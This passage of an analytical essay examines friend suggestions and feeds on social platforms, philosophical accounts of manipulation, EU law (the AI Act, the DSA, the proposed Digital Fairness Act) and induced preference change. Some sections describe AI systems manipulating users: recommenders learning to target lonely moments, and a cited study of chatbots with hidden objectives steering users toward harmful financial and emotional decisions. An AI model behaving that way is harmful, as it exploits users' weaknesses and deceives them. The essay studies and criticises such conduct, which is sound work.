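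The court also described friend lists that were out of date. After ten years on Facebook, many people's lists include someone they met once at a party and few of the people they now see. Friend suggestions may have contributed to this by making it easy to add people and giving users little reason to remove them. But connections who rarely post anything interesting can still be useful, as the LinkedIn experiments showed for job seekers.

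But the ranking may also be one reason friends post less. If Ruth posts holiday photos and only four people react, because the feed showed her other friends a cooking video instead, she may not bother next time. Meta would then record a shortage of friends' posts that its own feed had helped create. The court noted that social habits had shifted partly because of the other changes, including better recommendations and the arrival of TikTok.

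Facebook tested how much friends' posts mattered by showing some users 20% more of them and others 20% fewer. The time people spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group. In surveys, users had said they wanted more posts from friends, but the court gave more weight to what they did and concluded that they seemed to want Reels. The test result was reasonable evidence against the claim that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' posts. It is weaker evidence about what people value, because Agan and colleagues' work suggests that quick choices in a feed can differ from what people want when they stop to think. Ruth might watch a cooking video for a minute and look at a photo of Petra's new baby for five seconds, yet care much more about the photo.

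The test also measured only time spent on Facebook. Someone who sees 20% fewer posts from friends might use the app just as much but miss the news that an old friend is ill. The ruling gives the effect of Reels on total time on Instagram, but not how many minutes people with and without Reels spent on their friends' posts. That comparison would show whether the videos took time away from friends' posts or only added to people's total time on the app.

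## When influence counts as manipulation, in philosophy and European law

X's ranked feed changed some people's opinions, but a newspaper or a colleague can do that too. Calling an influence manipulation is usually a criticism, and philosophers disagree about what the criticism is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with an invented example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to give her a convincing reason. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes his plan seem more appropriate than it is. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

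Three hypothetical versions of Facebook's suggestion that Ruth add Colin, her former colleague, can serve as test cases. The plain version appears on a Tuesday morning with the words "9 mutual friends", which is true. The false version also says "Colin is looking for you", although Colin only uploaded his phone's address book. In the late-night version, the words are true, but the app waits to show the suggestion until Ruth has been scrolling alone for an hour on a Saturday night, because lonely people click more.

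### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. A librarian who moves the new novels nearer the door influences borrowers without their noticing, but this is not manipulation because it exploits no weakness. The weakness can be one that everyone has at times, such as tiredness, susceptibility to flattery or fear of missing out.

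Secrecy separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, which is hard for the victim to miss. One example in *Online Manipulation* (2019) is journalists' reporting that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. The late-night suggestion is a milder case of the targeting the journalists described.

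Susser and his co-authors think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply that people can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous. For example, Ruth might add Colin on a lonely Saturday, think it over on Sunday and be glad she did. Klenk and Hancock conclude that anyone who says manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

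The definition itself also has a problem, because some manipulation is open. Suppose that before they fell out, Anna told Ruth, "After all I did for you last year, you can't even come to my party?" Ruth knows Anna is trying to make her feel guilty, but she feels guilty anyway and goes. A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that Ruth still doesn't know how strongly the guilt is affecting her decision. But people rarely know how strongly anything affects them, including good arguments, so this reply risks making almost all influence count as hidden.

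*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on defining manipulation by AI, treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, but one that can mislead in particular cases.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

An older account handles Anna's case more easily. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that manipulation is among the most common wrongs people do to friends and loved ones, including people who would never steal or use violence. On his account, beliefs should be true, desires should fit the reasons a person has, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards.

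Whether someone is manipulating another person depends on the influencer's own standards. A father who thinks a river is dangerous doesn't manipulate his children by making them afraid of it, even if the river is safe. He does manipulate them if he knows it is safe and frightens them to keep their shoes dry. Likewise, Anna is reproaching Ruth if she believes Ruth has let her down, but manipulating her if she knows Ruth owes her nothing, even if she does it openly.

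Nagging is a harder case for Noggle. Suppose an app asks Ruth every day to upload her contacts, and on the twelfth day she gives in to make it stop. She believes nothing false, and her irritation is reasonable, yet many people would still call the app manipulative. Streaks raise the same difficulty, since users who keep one going may understand what they will lose if they stop.

Noggle's defenders can classify nagging as pressure, which is closer to weak coercion than to manipulation. Or they can argue that Ruth gives the prospect of a moment's relief more weight than she should, so her desire is faulty after all. The first reply is more convincing, but it means the account doesn't cover much of what people complain about in apps.

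### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a particular response and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons for responding that way. A persuader may want that response just as much, but chooses what to say to make those reasons clear.

This account covers both hidden and open manipulation. It covers Anna's choice of guilt, which she made because guilt works on Ruth. It also covers nagging, because a repeated request on the twelfth day gives Ruth no new reason to upload her contacts. Since carelessness is a failure to do something, the account requires no plot or malice, so it is easier to apply to companies and software. For instance, VK's friend-suggestion model learned from whether people accepted suggestions, regardless of why they did.

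The obvious objection is that the account covers too much. A café owner who plays soft music so that customers will stay for a second coffee does not consider whether they have reason to stay. Someone who wears a good suit to an interview reveals little about how well he can do the job. Few people would call either of them a manipulator.

One reply is to accept that the café owner is manipulating people slightly, but deny that manipulation is always wrong. How wrong it is would depend on other things, such as what the person loses by it and whether she could easily have resisted. This is consistent, but a regulator who showed that an app was manipulative in this sense would still have to show that it was doing something wrong.

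### Intent in a trained system

These accounts are mainly about people, and a recommender system has no motives like Anna's. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues identify incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four things to consider when judging whether an AI system manipulates.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so increases its reward in training or reduces its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If the reward is clicks and lonely people click more, a recommender has an incentive to wait for moments when people are lonely. It may also have an incentive to make people more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Such incentives are common, since a system's reward often depends on what people do and influencing them may take little effort.

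But a system might not act on an incentive, either because it never discovers the behaviour or because its designers ruled it out. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent separately from incentives. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* explains that they count a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition does not require consciousness or human-like thought, and is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.

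Suppose a model estimates that Ruth has a 4% chance of clicking on Colin on Tuesday morning and a 7% chance on Saturday night, so the software chooses Saturday. The model has learned that clicks go up when it is late, the user has been scrolling for a long time and nobody has messaged her. No engineer mentioned loneliness, and none of the inputs measures it.

On the functional definition, the software intends to get more clicks, because it compares times by their effect on clicks. It is less clear that it intends to exploit loneliness, a concept it may not represent. Another app might send all its suggestions on Saturday night because its servers are less busy then. Ruth might see the same message at the same moment and respond the same way, but that app would have no such intent.

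The engineers' intentions are not a reliable guide either, because engineers can choose a system's goal without choosing how it pursues that goal. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulation by chatbots, Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even when nobody had told them which tactics to use.

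Asking what the company knew may be more useful. If an analyst notices that people who seem lonely often click on late-night suggestions, and managers leave the system alone because clicks are up, the company has adopted the tactic even though nobody designed it. If nobody has looked for such patterns, the company may still be careless in Klenk's sense.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each account to the three versions of the suggestion.

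| | Plain version | False version | Late-night version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits weakness | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless Ruth knows about the timing |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Not manipulation | Manipulation, unless it is an honest mistake | Depends on whether loneliness distorts her judgement |
| Influence that ignores reasons | Possibly manipulation | Manipulation, unless the company took care to be accurate | Manipulation |
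| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Incentive but little else | Incentive and covertness, with intent likely | Incentive and covertness, with intent and harm disputed |

The accounts agree most closely about the false version, because lying is the least controversial form of manipulation. Even here, it matters why the sentence is false. If a software bug attached the wrong sentence to Colin's name, Noggle would call the result a mistake. On Klenk's account, it could still be manipulation if the company didn't care enough about accuracy to check.

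On Noggle's account, the late-night suggestion need not be manipulative, even though it reaches Ruth when she is lonely. Her loneliness is not a mistake if she really lacks company, and writing to an old colleague is a sensible response. The suggestion would be manipulative if it used her mood to make Colin seem a better friend than he is, or to make her forget why she stopped seeing him.

Disclosure would also matter more to Susser and his co-authors than to Klenk. Suppose the app added, "We are showing you this now because you often accept suggestions late at night." This would weaken their objection because the influence would no longer be hidden. Klenk's objection would mostly remain because the company would be just as indifferent to Ruth's reasons as before.

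Changing the company's purpose instead would answer much of Klenk's objection. Suppose it chose Saturday nights because people who reconnected then were happier about it a month later. The company would then be trying to reach Ruth when she had most reason to get in touch. But the timing would still be secret and would still depend on a mood she hadn't chosen to reveal.

Even the plain version could count as manipulation on Klenk's account. Nine mutual friends are a fair reason to consider Colin, but the app may display the number only because it raises acceptance. If the app would have displayed something irrelevant that raised acceptance more, Ruth got a good reason by luck.

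### The defence that something must come first

A platform can answer that it has no neutral option, because some name has to be at the top of the list. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument about choice architecture, their term for the way a setting presents options. A school cafeteria has to put some food first, and that food will sell better. They defend "nudges", changes in presentation that steer people towards better choices without forbidding anything or making other choices costly.

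The premise is true of friend suggestions. Alphabetical order would favour people whose names start with A, and random order would make Colin hard to find among strangers. A chronological feed favours friends who post often. Switching off the ranking would therefore not free Ruth from the design's influence.

But the need for some order doesn't justify every order. The cafeteria manager can put the fruit first because it is healthier or because the supplier pays for the position, and a parent could reasonably accept the first reason but object to the second. The need for an order also doesn't explain everything the app does in the three versions. The app has to put somebody first, but it doesn't have to claim that Colin is looking for Ruth, send a notification, or wait for a lonely moment to send it.

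The defence therefore works best against the complaint that a platform influences people at all. It is much weaker against the complaint Klenk and Noggle would make, that the platform chose a particular influence for a bad reason.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European law doesn't use any one of these accounts. Ruth lives in Bristol, outside the European Union, so suppose for the rest of this section that she has moved to Dublin.

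Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets several conditions at once. A trained friend-suggestion model would probably count as an AI system, because the Act's definition mentions software that infers how to generate recommendations.

The system must use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

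The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses a draft of the law, proposes interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' functional definition, so that a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a person does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines in February 2025 that go in a similar direction. They say that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended this. The Act's preamble adds that the ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm.

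The condition about decisions requires comparing what people decided with what they would have decided otherwise. An experiment like VK's can show that a new model led people to add friends they would not have added, though it can't identify which people. Since the article covers groups as well as individuals, this evidence could be enough to meet the condition.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary cases. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. The preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves manipulative. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

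Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness is not one of these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, points out that the Act does not legally define manipulation. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques is not limited to particular sectors, so the Center is mistaken when it says that the rules apply only to high-risk sectors such as healthcare and education and therefore do not cover video feeds. The ban is hard to apply to a feed because it requires proof of a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and serious harm, all three in the same case.

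### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms whether or not they use AI. Article 25(1) prohibits platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The prohibition does not require significant harm. The preamble refers to distortion "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator would not have to prove intent.

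Article 25(2) removes a large part of this protection by exempting from the prohibition any practice that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or its data protection law, the GDPR, already covers. A lie told to a consumer may therefore fall under consumer law, and secretly inferring someone's mood from personal data may fall under data protection law. Both can still be illegal, but a different authority may have to act and apply a different test.

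Article 25(3) lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including giving some choices more prominence than others, repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. These examples concern buttons and menus. It is less certain that Article 25 covers what a recommender system selects, or when, although sending a notification at a chosen moment could count as a way of operating an interface.

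Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several options for ordering items, users must be able to switch between them easily from the part of the interface where the items appear.

This would help Ruth only a little. She could learn that Facebook considers mutual friends and the likelihood of a response, but Article 27 does not entitle her to know why Colin appeared on Saturday night. It also does not require the platform to choose good criteria, so a company could comply by stating that it tries to maximise clicks.

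Article 38 applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. A platform that offers such an option for its main feed must therefore also offer one for friend suggestions. It is hard to see what a good one would be, because even suggesting friends of friends uses Ruth's personal data to predict whom she might know. Without such data, the app could offer little more than a search box or a list of popular accounts.

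Unlike these provisions, Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to consider what their design does to users over months. Platforms must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 34 does not mention addictive design, but the preamble lists interfaces that encourage "behavioural addictions" as a possible source of risks to well-being, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* notes.

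### The case against TikTok

The Commission has relied on Articles 34 and 35 against TikTok. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system (Verfassungsblog, 2026). *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

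Further preliminary findings, on the protection of minors, followed in July. The latest, issued on 6 November, concern which videos the feed recommends. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more the feed recommends others like it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls these sequences "rabbit holes" and considers them especially harmful to minors and vulnerable adults.

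TikTok allegedly failed both to assess the risk properly and to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its own risk assessments had identified some of the problems (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social platform's engagement-based recommender system.

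The findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission has to show that TikTok ran a risky system without taking enough care, but it doesn't have to prove that TikTok manipulated anyone. This resembles Klenk's idea of carelessness, except that Klenk is concerned with whether an influence was meant to help people see their reasons, and the DSA requires platforms to deal with foreseeable harm. A feed could therefore be safe even if it was designed without regard for what its users have reason to watch.

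### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would regulate design more extensively. This regulation would apply directly in every member state and replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which lawmakers wrote before the attention economy. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

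Article 10(1) would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10(1) would apply to every trader with an online interface and close the gap that Article 25(2) leaves. A blacklist would ban ten designs in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to this list without a new law.

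Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A design that keeps Ruth scrolling could therefore distort her "economic behaviour" even though she pays Facebook nothing.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that users would have to be able to disable such a feature if the company designed it to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Because foreseeable effects count, a company could not excuse itself by saying that a trained system had learned the tactic on its own.

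Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to disable the features themselves. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, which campaigned for stricter rules. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. That group already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will use the switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation, and she wants the law to rule out that defence.

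EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during the consultation that no new law is necessary because existing rules already address these harms. Their argument is reasonable for outright deception, which consumer law has long prohibited, but less persuasive for timing and repetition, where authorities have had to argue each case under general standards.

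The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If the proposal is adopted, its rules would apply to companies 12 months after it enters into force.

### Which suggestions the law would reach

The false version is the easiest to challenge. Telling Ruth that Colin is looking for her, when he isn't, is probably a misleading practice under existing consumer law if it is likely to make her open the app or stay on it. Article 25 of the DSA would cover it if consumer law did not. The Digital Fairness Act might blacklist it as a fake notification, and authorities would then not have to show that it changed anyone's behaviour. The AI Act would probably not apply, because an unwanted Facebook friend is rarely a significant harm. It might apply if the false message led an abuse survivor back to her abuser.

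The late-night version is a much less certain case. It does not deceive anyone about Colin, and one click on a lonely evening is unlikely to cause the serious harm that the AI Act requires. The argument under Article 25 is stronger, because secretly choosing the moment when Ruth is least likely to think carefully could impair her ability to make a free and informed decision. But a regulator would have to show that the article covers timing and that data protection law does not apply in its place.

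The Digital Fairness Act might not settle the matter. Its test for vulnerable consumers includes circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category such as children. Bereavement might be grave enough, but feeling lonely on an ordinary Saturday probably isn't. The general ban on manipulative interfaces could still apply to Ruth as an average consumer. In its impact assessment, the Commission had also favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising contains no such ban, and a friend suggestion isn't an advertisement anyway.

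If a very large platform did this to millions of people, Articles 34 and 35 would be the most promising legal route. The Commission could ask whether repeated late-night prompts worsened sleep or compulsive use, without deciding whether any single prompt was manipulative.

The plain version is lawful. The platform must explain its main criteria and offer an alternative without profiling, but no provision requires it to suggest Colin for Ruth's sake. On Klenk's account, the platform might be manipulating Ruth if it displays a true reason only because it works, but the law barely covers this kind of manipulation.

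Ruth may be unable to tell the late-night version from a plain suggestion that happened to arrive on a Saturday, because she can't see why the software chose that moment. Regulators have a better chance of finding out, because Article 40 of the DSA lets them require very large platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. They could ask whether the company had compared different times of day, what it had measured, and whether anyone had checked how people felt about their new friends the next morning.

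## Whether a change in preferences can be a harm

When a company asks people how they feel about their new friends, its app may already have changed what they look for in a friend. Suppose Ruth at first cares most about a few old friends, especially Petra, whom she has known since school. Facebook suggests Colin, then several members of his running club. The feed puts their posts near the top, Ruth replies, and they invite her on their runs. Petra rarely posts, so Ruth seldom sees her name in the feed. Two years later, Ruth spends most of her free evenings with the runners and hasn't spoken to Petra for a year. She says sincerely that she prefers her new friends.

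Suppose too that this is an induced preference shift, a change in what Ruth wants that would not have happened without the system. None of the experiments on suggestions and feeds has shown this, because none tracked what happened to people's old friends. Whether the change harmed Ruth is a separate question from whether the app manipulated her, because a trick can leave someone better off and open, honest influence can leave them worse off.

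### Desires, experience and friendship itself

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. On a desire theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. On a hedonist theory, how well it goes depends on the quality of the person's experience. On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

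Ruth used to want to stay close to Petra and now she doesn't, so a desire theorist has to decide whether the old wish still counts. Parfit thinks this depends partly on how a person loses a desire. If Ruth came to believe that Petra had always been unkind, she could reasonably ignore her old wish, because it rested on a judgement she now rejects. Parfit makes an exception for changes of mind that we regard as a corruption.

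Many desires fade without any change of judgement. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. If desires count equally no matter when a person has them, he still has a strong reason to write poems, which most people would find hard to believe. Ruth is in a similar position if she still thinks as well of Petra as ever but no longer thinks about her much.

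Parfit raises another problem with ignoring past desires by asking why, if it matters that a desire is over, it doesn't also matter that a future desire has not yet begun. His question applies to the argument that the app did Ruth good, because that argument relies on wishes she didn't have when the app started to influence her. Steven Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for the view that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

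Adding up satisfied desires would also make it too easy to benefit someone. Parfit imagines giving a person an addictive drug. She wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which she can always satisfy at once. The injection brings no pleasure, and the craving hurts only if she goes without. She would rather not be an addict, but that wish is weaker than her daily cravings, so adding up her satisfied desires implies that the drug has improved her life. He finds this implausible and prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole.

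A feed can do something similar on a smaller scale. Ruth may want to know forty times a day whether Colin has replied, and each look at her phone satisfies that wish. Global preferences don't include these small wishes. But Ruth's overall preference has reversed, whereas the addict preferred not to be addicted before the first injection and still does afterward.

A desire theorist can still argue that Ruth is worse off, by comparing how strong her preferences would be in each life. Parfit compares going to a party with staying in to read *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but extremely glad to have stayed in, reading gives him the better evening. Ruth could therefore be glad of the runners for the rest of her life and still have lost something better. But it is hard to find out how glad she would have been in a life she didn't lead.

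A hedonist would treat Ruth's stated preferences as only indirect evidence of whether the change harmed her. She might prefer the runners but feel lonelier than she would have with Petra. A researcher could learn more by messaging her at random moments to ask how she feels. On this view, if she enjoys her evenings more than she otherwise would have, the change did her good, however it came about. Parfit suggests that pain is bad because people dislike it, and points to drugs that leave a sensation unchanged but stop people minding it. By the same reasoning, if the feed taught Ruth to enjoy quick jokes with acquaintances, her enjoyment is as real as any other.

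An objective list theorist would look at the friendships. Parfit's examples of things that may be good for people include knowledge and being a good parent, and friendship is an obvious addition. If Petra would drive through the night to help Ruth and the runners would not, Ruth has lost something valuable even if she never misses it. If one of the runners has become as close to her as Petra was, she may have lost little except a shared history, which takes decades to replace.

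Parfit ends with a theory that combines these views. It might be good for someone to have things such as knowledge and mutual love while also strongly wanting them, and either alone might have little or no value. On this view, reviving the friendship with Petra would do Ruth little good unless she came to want it again. The runners would add little to her life if she wants their company but they barely notice when she is away. The view fits the example well because it explains how Ruth could have lost something important that she could not get back just by telephoning Petra.

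### Sour grapes

A new preference may deserve less trust because of how it arose. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare depends only on what individuals want, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The preface to the 2016 edition of his book *Sour Grapes* adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could not use their preferences to decide what to do.

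Ruth may have reasoned like the fox. When she stopped seeing Petra's posts, she may have assumed that Petra had lost interest in her and decided that Petra had always been rather dull. If so, the company could not defend its ranking by pointing out that Ruth doesn't want to see Petra's posts.

The comparison works only if Ruth thought the friendship was no longer available. She had Petra's number in her phone the whole time. If she knew Petra would be pleased to hear from her and went running anyway, she was neglecting a friend, and her preference was not adaptive in Elster's sense.

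People can also adjust their wishes deliberately. Ruth might decide that Leeds is too far for a weeknight and put her effort into friends nearby. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) goes through the possible answers. The difference can't be that one process has a cause, because both do. It also can't be that the fox's process is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness produce desires without anyone planning them, and nobody thinks those desires are suspect.

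A third answer is that a preference is acceptable if the person approves of having it. Colburn rejects this using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her wish to be obedient seems less trustworthy than her reluctance to wash the dishes, even though she disapproves of that reluctance.

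Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the explanation for a preference has to remain hidden from the person who holds it. The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted to himself why he did so. To test for this, someone could show Ruth which of Petra's posts the feed had left out and explain why. If she still preferred the runners, the objection would be much weaker.

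### When a platform's numbers take over

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a holiday that a relative took with two old friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends were counting their steps with Fitbits. They skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than friendship.

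He calls this value capture. It happens when someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. One of his examples is a person who joins Twitter to connect with people and ends up caring more about likes, retweets and followers.

Value capture can be hard to detect by asking people what they value. Nguyen describes cases in which someone keeps the same stated values but starts using a metric to apply them. Ruth might still say that she values loyalty, yet judge her friends by how fast they answer. Colin, who replies within minutes, would then seem more loyal than Petra, who never comments on anything but once took a week off work to look after Ruth following an operation.

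Nguyen's main objection is that people live better when they adjust their values to their own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. He enjoyed himself once he began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control. A number that has to work for millions of people cannot be adjusted to suit one of them. Reply counts, for example, suit friends who like typing, but Ruth and Petra may be at their best on a long walk.

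He does not think value capture is always wrong, and he allows that people can use a simple target while staying in charge of it. Ruth could aim to message one friend a day, then ask herself after a month whether she felt closer to anyone. But he thinks value capture has a drawback even when people choose it, because the values they borrow are crude.

The evidence is stronger for some metrics than for others. Nguyen relies on a detailed study of law school rankings, which found that most prospective students came to care about the rankings themselves. It is less clear that people come to value their friends according to metrics. The Snapchat users who sent pictures of the ceiling to maintain a streak seem to have known that the pictures were worthless, so at least some of them kept the streak going without believing that it measured the friendship.

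### Learning to want something new

People can learn what to value from friends, so outside influence on a person's values is not always suspect. Nguyen learned to love jazz from someone who explained what she heard in it, and he then developed his own tastes. The runners may have helped Ruth in the same way. Perhaps she had thought of running as a punishment until Colin took her out along the river at dawn.

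So her earlier self is not always the better judge. Parfit points out that people should trust their later values more if they expect to grow wiser, and their earlier values more if they expect to become corrupted. Neither assumption seems right in general. He observes that many poets make worse and worse choices when they revise their *Selected Poems*.

Sometimes the earlier self can't judge the change. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires may have altered their desires, and nobody can know what it is like beforehand. Her main real example is having a first child.

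Close relationships can have this effect gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together a person may have become someone she could not have imagined. It adds that small changes can also move partners apart without either noticing until the gap is large. Ruth may have experienced both at once, growing close to the runners while drifting away from Petra.

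This supports Ruth's new preference only up to a point, because she has had friends all her life and knew roughly what new ones would be like. Paul's problem also arises for someone facing a choice, but Ruth made hundreds of small decisions about whose post to answer and never had to choose between Petra and the runners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards a value they only partly grasp, as a beginner who hopes to appreciate wine does. Ruth was doing this if she joined the runners hoping to become someone who loves running, but she had no such aim in neglecting Petra.

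### Weighing earlier and later selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that a person facing such a change should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The choice then resembles a group decision, in which each self's view has some weight. Leaving out Ruth's younger selves for simplicity, the calculation for each possible life is:

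value of a life = w × (Ruth's rating of it at the start) + (1 − w) × (her rating of it two years later, if she is living it)

Here w is the weight of her earlier view. Suppose that at the start she rates life with her old friends at 8 and life with the runners at 3. Two years later, she would rate life with the runners at 8 if she were living it, or life with her old friends at 7 if she had kept them. Life with the runners scores higher on her later ratings alone. With equal weights, life with her old friends scores 7.5 and life with the runners 5.5. Life with the runners scores higher only if w is less than 1/6.

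The method makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weights. A company that chose them could approve almost any change by giving enough weight to the future self it expected to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it assumes a score of 8 means the same before and after the change. Pettigrew has proposed a way to align the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is still an open question.

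The philosopher R. A. Briggs would give priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had if her life had gone differently. This avoids having to guess what Ruth would have wanted in a different life. But it favors whoever influences her, because the feed helps determine which preferences she ends up having.

### Whether Ruth approves afterwards

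A simpler standard is whether people approve of the result. Thaler and Sunstein, who defend nudges, say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged by Themselves'*, a reply to a critic, Sunstein (2017) divides the cases into three types. In the first, people already know what they want, like Luke, who has heart disease and is glad of text reminders to take his medicine. In the second, people struggle with self-control, like Ted, who wants to stop smoking and quits because of the pictures on cigarette packets. The standard works well in both cases. It would also work for a reminder to call Petra, if Ruth wanted to call her and kept forgetting.

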